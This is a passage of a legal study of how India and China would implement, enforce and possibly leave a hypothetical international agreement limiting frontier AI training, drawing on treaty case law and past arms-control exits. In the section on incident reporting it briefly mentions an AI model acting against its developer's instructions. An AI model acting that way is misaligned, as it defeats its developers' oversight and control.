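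Article 253 lets Parliament legislate to implement a treaty even on subjects that normally belong to the state legislatures, such as police, land and public health. This gives India in writing a power that American judges had to infer in *Missouri v. Holland*. The article also covers "any decision made at any international conference, association or other body". Parliament passed its air pollution act of 1981 to carry out decisions of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, whose declaration was not a treaty. It could legislate on AI in the same way to carry out a summit declaration.

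### When the government needs a statute

The Indian Supreme Court's leading case on treaties concerned the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh between the Indian state of Gujarat and Pakistan. India and Pakistan fought over the border in 1965 and agreed to accept a tribunal's decision. In 1968 the tribunal gave Pakistan about 350 of the 3,500 square miles it claimed. Several Indians, including the politician Madhu Limaye, asked the court to stop the government from handing over the land without a constitutional amendment.

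In *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel v. Union of India* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government could by itself, without a constitutional amendment, carry out a tribunal's award on the border with Pakistan in the Rann of Kutch. A 1960 ruling had required an amendment before India could give Pakistan territory that was undoubtedly Indian. The border in the Rann had always been uncertain, so the tribunal had only settled where it ran.

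Chief Justice Mohammad Hidayatullah wrote that the executive cannot gain new rights against citizens by making a treaty, and that a convention alone cannot create a crime. Justice J. C. Shah, in a separate opinion, gave the test that later courts have used. The government needs a statute if a treaty restricts people's rights or modifies the law. Otherwise, it can perform the treaty without one. Nobody lived, farmed or owned property in the disputed parts of the Rann, so the award needed no statute.

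In *Jolly George Verghese v. The Bank of Cochin* (1980), a treaty did conflict with a possible reading of a statute. Two debtors owed the bank 250,000 rupees under a court judgment. A court had seized control of all their land and buildings, but it also issued a warrant to jail them without checking whether they could pay. The civil procedure code allowed courts to jail a debtor who had the means to pay or "has had" them since the judgment. Read literally, that included someone who had the money after the judgment but could no longer pay. Article 11 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India had joined in 1979, forbids jailing people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract.

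Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer held that the covenant did not bind Indian courts until Parliament changed the law. But, like British judges, he interpreted an ambiguous statute to fit India's treaties. He also relied on Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. He therefore read the code to require bad faith or a present ability to pay, and the debtors won their appeal.

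The strictest modern decision concerns tax. India's tax treaties with the Netherlands, France and Switzerland contain a most-favoured-nation clause. If India later grants a lower rate to another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that rate "shall also apply". India had agreed on a 5% rate for certain dividends with Slovenia, Lithuania and Colombia, which all later joined the OECD. Dutch, French and Swiss companies then claimed the 5% rate instead of 10%.

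In *Assessing Officer v. Nestle SA* (2023), the Supreme Court held that any change to the existing tax rules needs its own notification, as SCC Online's *Notification under Section 90(1) of Income Tax Act mandatory for giving effect* reports. This reversed the Delhi High Court, which had agreed with the companies that the clause applied automatically and needed no further notification. The companies had a good argument, because section 90 of the Income Tax Act let the government bring tax treaties into force by publishing a notification, and it had already notified these treaties, including the clause. The Supreme Court also held that the third country must already have been an OECD member when it made its treaty with India, so the companies would have lost on that ground too.

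Goel (2023), in *Democratizing International Tax Law*, welcomed the ruling as confirming that the executive's international commitments are not law until they meet the conditions in a statute, but the law firm AZB & Partners (2023) found it badly reasoned. The companies' reading of the clause was more natural, but a treaty's wording cannot determine how the treaty enters Indian law, and the court followed *Maganbhai* on that point.

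The new Income-tax Act, which replaced the old one on 1 April 2026, keeps the notification method in section 159. A Taxmann commentary, *Do India's 90-Plus DTAA Notifications Survive the ITA 2025 Repeal?*, asks whether notifications issued under the old act are still in force. The same question would arise for any AI limit that depended on a notification if Parliament replaced the act under which it was issued.

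### Binding rules from an unenacted convention

*Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997) had the opposite outcome. After the gang rape of a social worker in a Rajasthan village, activists and women's organisations asked the Supreme Court to protect women from sexual harassment at work. India had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993, but no Indian statute dealt specifically with workplace harassment.

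Chief Justice J. S. Verma held that such harassment violates the constitutional rights to equality, to life and to practise an occupation. He used the convention to interpret those rights, then laid down rules for every workplace, public or private. Employers had to prohibit harassment and set up complaints committees, each chaired by a woman, with women as at least half its members and at least one outsider. The court's definition of harassment follows a recommendation by the UN committee that monitors the convention almost word for word, although such recommendations do not bind governments. The rules were to remain binding "until suitable legislation is enacted". Parliament passed its own act 16 years later, in 2013.

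The International Labour Organization's training centre classifies *Vishaka and others v. State of Rajasthan and others* as a case that used international law as a guide to interpreting domestic law. The court went further, because it wrote a code that employers had to follow. But the government had agreed to the rules through its solicitor general, so the court was not overriding ministers. It also created no offence, but told employers to report conduct that was already criminal and asked the central and state governments to consider legislation to make private employers comply.

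### When judges fill a gap and when they demand a statute

Verma required that the convention help define a fundamental right, that it not conflict with Indian law, and that no domestic law already occupy the field. The companies in *Nestle* failed the last condition because a detailed tax code already set the rate and specified how a treaty could change it. They also had no fundamental right to rely on.

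| Case | Indian law on the point | Use of the treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maganbhai* | None that the award changed | To justify an act of the government | The government could act without a statute |
| *Verghese* | A statute open to two readings | To choose between the readings | The debtors' reading prevailed |
| *Vishaka* | Fundamental rights, but no statute | To spell out what the rights require | Binding rules until Parliament legislated |
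| *Nestle* | A detailed tax statute | To change the tax rate | No effect without a notification |

The cases are still not fully consistent. *Vishaka* put new duties on private employers, and under Shah's test a treaty that does so needs a statute. The court avoided the contradiction by treating the constitution as the source of the duties and the convention only as evidence of what the constitution meant. That approach works for a broad right such as equality but would work badly for a technical limit such as a cap on arithmetic operations, because nothing in the Indian constitution implies a particular number.

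### India's present AI rules

India has no general AI statute. On 5 November 2025 its technology ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which combine new institutions with voluntary measures (AZB & Partners, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance*, 2025). The drafting committee concluded that existing laws could deal with a substantial portion of the risks (Khaitan & Co, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) describes the approach as "lightweight".

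India's first binding duties written for AI took effect on 20 February 2026. They are rules under the Information Technology Act 2000 and cover only online intermediaries and realistic synthetic content such as deepfakes, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains. The ministry can issue more rules under the act, but they cannot go beyond the act itself, which does not mention the scale of AI training.

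### The six clauses in India

The training limit in clause 1 restricts what companies may do, so under Shah's test it needs a statute. The constitution also guarantees citizens the right to carry on a business, which the state may restrict only by law. Parliament would not need Article 253 for this clause, because it already has power over subjects that appear on none of the constitution's lists.

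Until then, the government could use two weaker tools. It can restrict imports under the Foreign Trade Act of 1992, as it did in August 2023 when it announced that importers of laptops and servers would need a licence. That could slow purchases of AI chips, most of which come from abroad, but would not affect chips already in the country. Ministers could also refuse to let developers exceed the limit on state-subsidised computing power, since nobody has a right to the subsidy.

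In the meantime, a campaign group might ask the Supreme Court to fill the gap, arguing that the right to life requires the limit. In 2024 the court recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. But in the same judgment it withdrew its earlier order to bury power lines across a large area to protect a rare bird, and asked an expert committee to work out where burying them was feasible. The court would probably be similarly cautious about AI training, pressing the government to act without setting a limit itself.

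Clause 2, on inspectors, also needs a statute, and the model is the Chemical Weapons Convention Act 2000. India ratified the convention in 1996 and Parliament passed the act four years later, but the government did not bring it into force until July 2005. By then the government had already declared its own stockpile of chemical weapons and begun destroying it, which it could do without a statute because this affected nobody's rights. Only the act extended the convention's prohibitions to private people and provided for inspections of their plants. An AI agreement could follow the same course, limiting the government's own computers years before it limited companies. If the new act gave state police a role in the inspections, Article 253 would protect it from the objection that policing belongs to the states.

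India could begin to perform clause 3 immediately. Directions that the government's computer emergency team issued in 2022 require companies and data centres to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. The government could pass those reports on to other countries. The directions might not cover a serious failure that involved no attack, such as a model acting against its developer's instructions.

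Article 253 suits clause 4 unusually well because it expressly covers decisions by international bodies. Under *Nestle*, a lower limit would probably still have no effect on companies until the government published it, even if Parliament had enacted the original limit. The act should therefore let the government adopt each new limit by notification, as the tax statute does. Courts allow Parliament to delegate such details as long as the act settles the policy.

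Clause 5, the remedy, is the clause judges could most plausibly apply without a statute. In 1993 the Supreme Court awarded 150,000 rupees to Nilabati Behera, whose son had died in police custody, and cited the covenant on civil and political rights in support of compensation for violations by the state. If a faulty government system cut off someone's welfare payments, that person could rely on the case and ask the court to treat clause 5 as similar support for compensation.

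A claim against a private developer would be harder. *Vishaka* reached private employers, and in 2023 a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce the rights to free expression and to life against private parties too. But the developer would argue that Parliament has already legislated on the subject, at least for harm involving personal data. The 2023 data protection act imposes fines that go to the government and gives the injured person no compensation. A court could treat that as Parliament's choice, which would rule out the *Vishaka* method, or as a gap that the court could fill. The first reading is safer for harms the act clearly covers, and the second is stronger for others, such as discrimination by a hiring system.

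The executive decides whether to withdraw under clause 6. The government has terminated dozens of investment treaties and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan without a vote in Parliament. It could leave the example agreement the same way, but, as in Britain, a training limit that Parliament had written into a statute as a number would remain in force.

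## Treaties in China, where no constitutional rule settles their effect

China's constitution specifies which bodies make treaties but not what legal effect those treaties have inside the country. Chinese judges apply some treaties directly and refuse to apply others. This practice does not fully match either the British rule, that a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until the legislature acts, or the Dutch rule, that judges apply suitable treaty clauses themselves.

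### Who makes a treaty

The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), about 170 members who legislate between the full congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The president then ratifies them in line with that decision. Articles 67, 81 and 89 of the constitution set out these powers (English text in BIICL and CIL, *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice*, 2012).

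The NPC Standing Committee's 1990 law on how China concludes treaties defines which agreements need ratification, including political treaties, border treaties, extradition treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The State Council can approve most others. In practice, according to Cai in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, the State Council approved many bilateral tax and investment agreements on its own, although they should have counted as important agreements, which need ratification.

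It could hardly do the same with the example agreement, because that agreement is political and its own terms would probably require ratification. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996.

State Council regulations in force since January 2023 specify ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee, and they require ministries' lawyers to check a draft against domestic law before anyone signs it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Ministries must also report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, so the decisive choice on an AI treaty would come before the legal procedure began.

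The 1990 treaty law does not seem due to change soon. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), as amended in April, does not include a revision of the law among its 34 scheduled bills.

China can ratify a treaty very quickly. It signed the convention creating the International Organization for Mediation on 30 May 2025, and the Standing Committee ratified it on 27 June (NPC Observer, 2025). China had promoted that convention, so a treaty that restricted Chinese companies might take longer.

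### An unsettled rank

The only clear rule on the status of treaties in Chinese law is that they rank below the constitution. Article 30 of the NPC Standing Committee's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides that treaties "shall not contravene the Constitution". Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, calls this the first time a Chinese statute has explicitly ranked treaties against the constitution, and argues that it widens the Standing Committee's power of constitutional review.

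Officials check for conflicts with the constitution while China is still concluding the treaty. The NPC Constitution Office's *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), an official opinion on the draft of that law, reports that nobody has yet found a conflict in more than 500 multilateral conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties. That record could reflect careful screening or an undemanding test. An AI company has no equivalent of the French referral to the Constitutional Council before ratification.

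How treaties rank against statutes is unsettled. Zhao (2010), in *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位*, argues that they rank below the constitution but above statutes, and notes that dozens of statutes expressly require judges to apply treaties. But those clauses may suggest the opposite, since the legislature would not need them if a general rule gave treaties priority. The Standing Committee also passes many statutes itself, which suggests that the treaties it ratifies have the same rank and that a later statute could override them, as in Germany and the United States. The 1990 law gives Zhao's reading some support because it requires the Standing Committee's ratification for treaties that conflict with statutes, which implies that a ratified treaty may depart from them.

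### Three ways a treaty takes effect

Some Chinese statutes give treaties priority over their own provisions. The Civil Procedure Law requires judges to apply a treaty's provision where it differs from the statute, unless China has made a reservation. Article 268 of the 1992 Maritime Law contained a similar clause. A revised Maritime Law, which changed the rules on which law governs foreign-related matters, took effect on 1 May 2026 (Ye, 2025, *人大常委会丨新修订的海商法自2026年5月1日起施行*).

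The legislature has removed some of these clauses. In 2014 it dropped one from the law on suits against the government. The broadest clause, in the 1986 civil law, lapsed when the Civil Code replaced that law in 2021.

*The government rewrites domestic law to match the treaty.* Before and after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, China reviewed about 2,300 national laws, regulations and ministry rules and changed or repealed many of them. Judges then apply the revised domestic law and need not consider the treaty.

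*Courts apply the treaty directly.* Without the old civil law clause, judges had no general basis for doing so. The Supreme People's Court (2023) supplied one for foreign-related civil and commercial cases, in an interpretation that has bound lower courts since 1 January 2024. A case is foreign-related if, for instance, one party is foreign or the relevant events took place abroad. In such a case the treaty prevails over a conflicting Chinese law, except where China has made a reservation. A foreign buyer who sues a Chinese seller can therefore rely on the UN convention on the sale of goods.

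According to the court's press announcement, the Supreme People's Court's interpretation concerns treaties that govern personal and property relations between equals (translated in Du and Yang, *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues*, 2024). A limit on AI training governs the relation between a state and its companies, so it falls outside that description. The interpretation also does not cover criminal cases, suits against the government or disputes with no foreign element.

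Under one article, if the parties to a contract refer to a treaty that does not bind China, a court may use the treaty to determine what they owe each other, provided the result does not violate mandatory Chinese rules or harm the public interest. A Chinese developer that promised a foreign customer it would respect the example agreement's training limit could therefore face a claim for breach of contract before China had ratified the agreement.

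### Why trade law stays out of court

Courts took the opposite approach to WTO law. WTO members must let traders challenge government decisions, so the Supreme People's Court issued rules for such cases, effective 1 October 2002, according to Lehman Law's *The Regulations of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* (2002). Under the rules, judges must decide these cases on the basis of Chinese laws and regulations. A vice-president of the court said at the time that companies could not sue under WTO rules and judges could not cite them as the basis for a ruling.

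The treaty matters only if a Chinese provision has two or more reasonable meanings, and judges must then choose the one that fits China's treaty obligations. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in *Portugal v. Council*. Chinese courts would probably treat an AI training limit like WTO law, because officials would enforce it against companies.

### The limit in Article 31

The Foreign Relations Law requires the state to perform its treaties in good faith (Article 30) and to take "due measures" to carry them out (Article 31). Article 31 adds that carrying out a treaty "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". The Supreme People's Court's interpretation bars judges from applying a treaty if doing so would cause such harm.

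Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law bars applying treaties in ways that harm national security. It covers every treaty and every authority, so it is broader than the rule in many countries that lets judges refuse to apply foreign law that offends public policy. The law does not specify who decides whether a treaty harms national security. A government could describe any restriction on advanced AI as a security risk, so a training limit would always be open to that objection. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, however, the objection would not excuse a breach towards the other parties.

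### How China carries out the chemical weapons ban

China implements arms control treaties by rewriting its own rules. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. The regulations divide chemicals into four categories that largely follow the convention's. Producers of the most dangerous chemicals need special approval from the central government, and factories must report what they make. A company that produces listed chemicals without approval and does not stop when told to faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), and provincial governments can shut it down in serious cases.

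Heavier punishment needed a statute, because only the legislature can create crimes under Chinese law. In December 2001 the Standing Committee amended the criminal law to punish people who endanger the public by illegally making, trading or storing toxic substances. International inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times.

The State Council did all of this without a vote in the legislature, except for the criminal amendment. Hong Kong has kept the British dualist rule, and its legislature did not pass an ordinance on the convention until 2003. A Chinese AI company with a data centre in Hong Kong could likewise remain free of the training limit there until Hong Kong legislated. This is so even though Beijing can extend defence treaties to the territory without first seeking its agreement, as China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International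 Treaties* (2022) notes.

### Enforcing the training limit with existing rules

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States or India, but its rules mostly concern what AI services show the public. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists AI legislation only among projects for research and drafting. Officials who wanted to enforce clause 1 immediately would have to adapt rules written for other purposes.

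| Existing rule | What officials could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Demand a security assessment before a chatbot reaches the public | Exempts models that developers do not offer to the public |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Review data processing that may affect national security | Works case by case and sets no limit on computing power |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2025) | Review equipment that operators of critical infrastructure buy | Covers purchases, not training |
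| Energy reviews of construction projects | Refuse permission for new data centres | Does not reach existing ones |

The Data Security Law is the strongest of these because the results of its security reviews are final, so a company cannot appeal to a court. Officials could argue that training a very large model is data processing that affects national security. Regulators have used security reviews aggressively before. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and the company accepted the penalty.

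Officials can also act without publishing a rule. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. A similar instruction to the few companies able to exceed the training limit would probably work for a time, but other governments could not read it or check whether it was still in force.

A State Council regulation like the one on chemicals would be the better course. It could require a licence for large training runs and punish violations with fines and closure. But it would not cover the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission and follow its regulations. To limit military models too, the commission would have to issue its own order or issue the regulation jointly with the State Council, as it has done for arms exports.

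### Who could go to court

A company could not ask a court to strike down the regulation, because the law on suits against the government excludes challenges to State Council regulations and to acts of state in defence and diplomacy. The company could sue over a particular fine and argue that it had stayed within the limit or that officials had followed the wrong procedure. It could also write to the Standing Committee, which accepts proposals from anyone to review whether a regulation conflicts with the constitution or a statute, but the company would have no right to a ruling.

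One case suggests that Chinese officials could punish a company based on a treaty alone. In 2005 a businessman named Li announced that he owned the moon and set up a Beijing company to sell plots on it. The authorities penalised the company for violating the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to claim the moon, and two courts upheld the penalty. The appeal court held that citizens and organisations had no right to claim it either. Ma (2018), then a senior treaty official at the foreign ministry, presented the case as a model in *Domestic Judges and International Law in the Practice of China*.

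US or EU judges would be unlikely to apply a duty of states to a private company in this way. But the moon case is a weak basis for enforcing clause 1. Press reports at the time said the penalty was for profiteering, a domestic offence, so the treaty mainly served to show that Li had nothing to sell. The Outer Space Treaty also imposes its ban directly, while clause 1 leaves each state to impose one.

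A citizen who sued to make the government enforce the limit would have even less legal support. China has no counterpart to the Dutch *Urgenda* case, and its courts would probably treat such a claim as a matter of foreign policy.

The best evidence on clause 5, the remedy, comes from human rights treaties. *How Chinese Courts Apply International Human Rights Treaties?* (China Justice Observer, 2021) reports that the researcher Dai Ruijun found 57 cases up to November 2018 in which a party, a prosecutor or a court had cited such a treaty. The parties raised the treaty in 49 of them, and the court avoided the point in 41 of those. In one of the remaining cases, a Chongqing court held in 2018 that such treaties need domestic legislation first.

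Judges have been more willing to use a treaty where Chinese law doesn't address the issue. No statute covered custody of children born through surrogacy, for example, so when a Shanghai court decided such a case in 2015, it relied on the best-interests principle in the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

A foreigner harmed by a Chinese company's AI system might have a slightly better claim under clause 5 than a Chinese citizen would, since the court's 2023 interpretation covers only foreign-related cases. But a judge could reject the claim because the example agreement is a security treaty. Either person would have a stronger claim under China's 2021 personal information law, which lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and requires the company to prove that it was not at fault for harm caused by its handling of their data.

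### The other clauses

International inspectors could enter data centres under clause 2, following the chemical weapons model. They would not need a warrant from a Chinese judge, but the Data Security Law and the state secrets law restrict what a company may show foreigners, so the new regulation would have to expressly authorise their access.

Clause 3 would require little change in China. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious network incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, and this covers software defects as well as attacks. Beijing could pass these reports to other parties, as it could with Washington through their agreed incident channel.

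Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law is a useful model for clause 4. Under it, the foreign ministry issues a notice of binding UN Security Council sanctions, and everyone in China must then comply. A regulation could make each lower training limit that the technical body sets binding in the same way, with a ministry notice as the only domestic step.

Clause 6 would involve the Standing Committee again, because under Article 19 of the 1990 law China leaves a treaty by the same procedure it used to join. The State Council could not formally withdraw from a ratified agreement by itself.

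### Quick to comply and quick to stop

The favourable view of this system is that once the leadership decides to comply, nobody inside China can obstruct it. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, made the general argument in the 1980s, praising a system in which decisions are "promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters" (quoted in Cai). A training limit could take effect in China within weeks, while in the United States it could spend years in litigation and in France it could need a constitutional amendment.

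China's record on the ozone layer supports this view. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and, with money from the protocol's fund, ended almost all production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline for developing countries. China also complied when the WTO ruled against its limits on rare earth exports in 2014. It ended the quotas and export duties within a year, although no Chinese court could have ordered it to.

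Factories do not always comply with the central government's decisions, however. After 2013, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected rising emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The government tightened enforcement against illegal producers, who had evaded the ban for years, and by 2019 emissions had returned to their earlier level.

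Sceptics reply that the government could abandon the limit as easily as it imposed it. Cai describes an executive that often acts "without meaningful check" and courts that cooperate with it. The State Council could suspend its own regulation at any time, and no company, citizen or judge could insist that the treaty was still in force. The 1990 law requires the Standing Committee to approve a withdrawal, but the committee works under the same party leadership as the State Council.

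The South China Sea dispute is the main evidence for this view. In July 2016, in a case the Philippines brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The convention makes such awards final and binding. China had refused to take part, arguing that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, and it declared the award null and void the same day.

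Chinese courts supported the government's position. Three weeks after the award, two sets of rules from the Supreme People's Court took effect, setting out how judges handle cases arising in waters under Chinese jurisdiction. The court had adopted both before the award, but a Chinese commentator whom Cai cites saw them as a way to protect China's claims there.

China's response to the award shows that it will defy a tribunal over territory, which its leaders rank above almost everything else. It does not show that China abandons treaties lightly, since it remains a party to the law of the sea convention. The United States also refused to comply with the ICJ's 1986 judgment that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. But the two countries differ in domestic law. An American president who stopped honouring an AI treaty would still face a statute that only Congress could repeal and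 that federal courts would go on applying.

Whether China would treat a training limit more like the ozone rules or the award depends on how its leadership sees advanced AI. A cap on commercial developers looks like industrial regulation, which China has often accepted when it gained something in return, but a cap on the army's own models touches more directly on sovereignty and invites the objection in Article 31.

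Other governments could reduce the risk somewhat by asking China to put the limit in a statute. The State Council could not then lift it without the Standing Committee, which publishes its laws, so other governments would at least see a formal repeal. They would have to depend on the inspectors in clause 2 to detect a quiet failure to enforce the limit, as the ozone treaty's parties depended on monitoring stations outside China.

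## Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

A government that no longer wants to keep a treaty can withdraw, which ends the treaty for that state alone, usually after a period of notice. If the treaty has an end date, the government can wait for it to expire, which releases all the parties at once. It can also try to suspend the treaty, which pauses the duties while the treaty stays in force. A state that simply stops performing commits a breach, so it still owes full performance and may owe reparation too.

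Governments sometimes describe a breach as a suspension, so it matters what the law allows.

### The rules for leaving

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave or suspend a treaty only in a way that the treaty or the convention permits. Article 54 lets a state leave under the treaty's own exit clause, such as clause 6 of the example agreement, or at any time if all the other parties consent.

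If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, a party must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General, the covenant's depositary, replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea is still a party. Deleting clause 6 from an AI agreement would therefore make the agreement harder to leave, but some governments would then refuse to join.

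Article 62 lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. In 1997 Hungary invoked this rule before the ICJ to justify abandoning a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court rejected all of these grounds and said that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

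*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This is doubtful, because such a change is the most obvious risk of any limit that some countries have not accepted, and a government could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it.

A government that suspected a rival of secret training would do better to rely on Article 60, which covers serious breaches. In a treaty among many states, one party can suspend its own duties if another's breach radically changes every party's position. A training limit fits that description, since one prohibited run could remove everyone else's reason for holding back. The government would still need evidence, and it would normally have to notify the other parties and wait three months for objections, unless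 the matter was especially urgent.

Under Article 70, leaving releases a state from future duties but does not affect obligations that arose earlier. If a state let a company exceed the training limit in March and left the agreement in June, it would still be responsible for the March run. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC) in March 2019, but six years later the court had its former president Rodrigo Duterte in custody over killings from the years when the country was a member.

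### "Extraordinary events" and North Korea

Most arms control treaties since the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests have a similar exit clause. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires three months. The departing state must explain the events to the UN Security Council, but the clause gives neither the council nor the other parties the power to overrule its decision. Having to give reasons mainly makes leaving politically harder.

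North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that its exit would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the notice period.

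Many governments did not accept this. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one and restarting it ten years later. The parties to the NPT have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. After its first nuclear test, in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal and imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. An AI agreement could at least remove the legal doubt by requiring a state that revokes a notice to give a new one, with the full notice period, if it later decides to withdraw.

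### Exits since 2024

| Treaty | Who acted | Notice period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 6 months | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Landmine ban | Finland | 6 months | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Poland | 6 months | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Energy Charter Treaty | EU | 1 year | Left on 28 June 2025 |
| ICC statute | Hungary | 1 year | Cancelled its exit on 29 May 2026 |
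| New START | None needed | None | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Indus Waters Treaty | India | None given | Arbitrators ruled that the treaty is still in force |

The five countries that left the 1997 landmine ban all border Russia, which never joined it. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. Finke worries that members would similarly leave an agreement limiting AI because of a country outside it.

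The landmine ban also bars states from completing their withdrawal while they are at war. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no suspension clause, and several parties objected. Drafters of an AI agreement might want a similar wartime rule, since governments would be most tempted to train larger military models during a war. Ukraine's response suggests that the rule would not restrain a government that thought its survival was at stake.

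New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It had a ten-year term that could be extended once, by up to five years, and the two governments extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although the treaty had no suspension clause, and said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing some data in response. When the treaty expired in 2026, neither government needed to give notice or a reason.

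Investment treaties are harder to escape. The Energy Charter Treaty lets foreign energy companies bring claims against governments before arbitrators, and the EU left because the treaty also protected fossil fuel projects. But investments made before a member leaves stay protected for 20 years after its exit, which for the EU means until June 2045. Italy left in 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper started a claim against it the following year over a refused drilling permit. The arbitrators awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022. A review committee annulled the award in 2025, but for reasons unrelated to Italy's exit.

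After losing a case to an Australian mining company in 2011 and facing a series of further claims, India began giving notice in 2016 to end its investment treaties with 58 countries. Many of these treaties contain similar clauses, which protect existing investments for another 10 or 15 years. Article 70 permits this because it releases the parties from their obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise.

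### India's treaty in abeyance

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan. It has no clause that lets one side withdraw, and it remains in force until both governments ratify a new treaty ending it. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denies any part in the attack.

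Pakistan already had a case under the treaty before a court of arbitration in The Hague, about the design of Indian hydroelectric plants. In June 2025 the arbitrators ruled that India's announcement did not limit their power to decide the case, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025) reported. Pakistan then asked them to rule on the treaty's status. On 31 August 2026 all five arbitrators held that the treaty "remains fully in force".

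India took no part in the proceedings, so the arbitrators examined its public reasons for suspending the treaty. *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (Hussain, 2026) lists these as sovereignty, Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate, terrorism, and changes such as population growth and climate change. The arbitrators rejected them all and found no rule that lets a state suspend a treaty merely because it is sovereign. They also restricted some concrete work at the Ratle plant until shortly after a separate expert decides on the plant's design, probably in July 2027.

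The Indian government regards the arbitrators as "illegally constituted" and their award as void, and is keeping the treaty suspended, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026). Pakistan therefore has a clear ruling and no way to enforce it. The ruling still has some value, because a state harmed by a breach may lawfully retaliate in ways that would otherwise be illegal. If a government put an AI training limit "in abeyance" overnight, a similar ruling would let the other parties retaliate lawfully. But the example agreement does not provide for arbitration, so there might be no court that could issue one.

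### Hungary's reversal and the role of parliaments

Viktor Orbán's government announced in April 2025 that Hungary would leave the International Criminal Court, as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrived in Budapest despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Hungary's parliament approved the withdrawal, and the one-year notice period began on 2 June. In July the court's judges found that Hungary had broken its duty to arrest Netanyahu, and withdrawing would not have erased that finding.

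Orbán lost the April 2026 election. On 27 May the new parliament voted by 133 to 37 to cancel Hungary's exit from the International Criminal Court, according to D&T's *Parliament Revokes Hungary's Withdrawal from ICC* (2026). The government withdrew its notification two days later, four days before the exit would have taken effect, according to the United Nations' notice *Hungary* (2026). Hungary has therefore remained a member without a break. If the notice period had been six months, as in the landmine ban, Hungary would have been out before the election.

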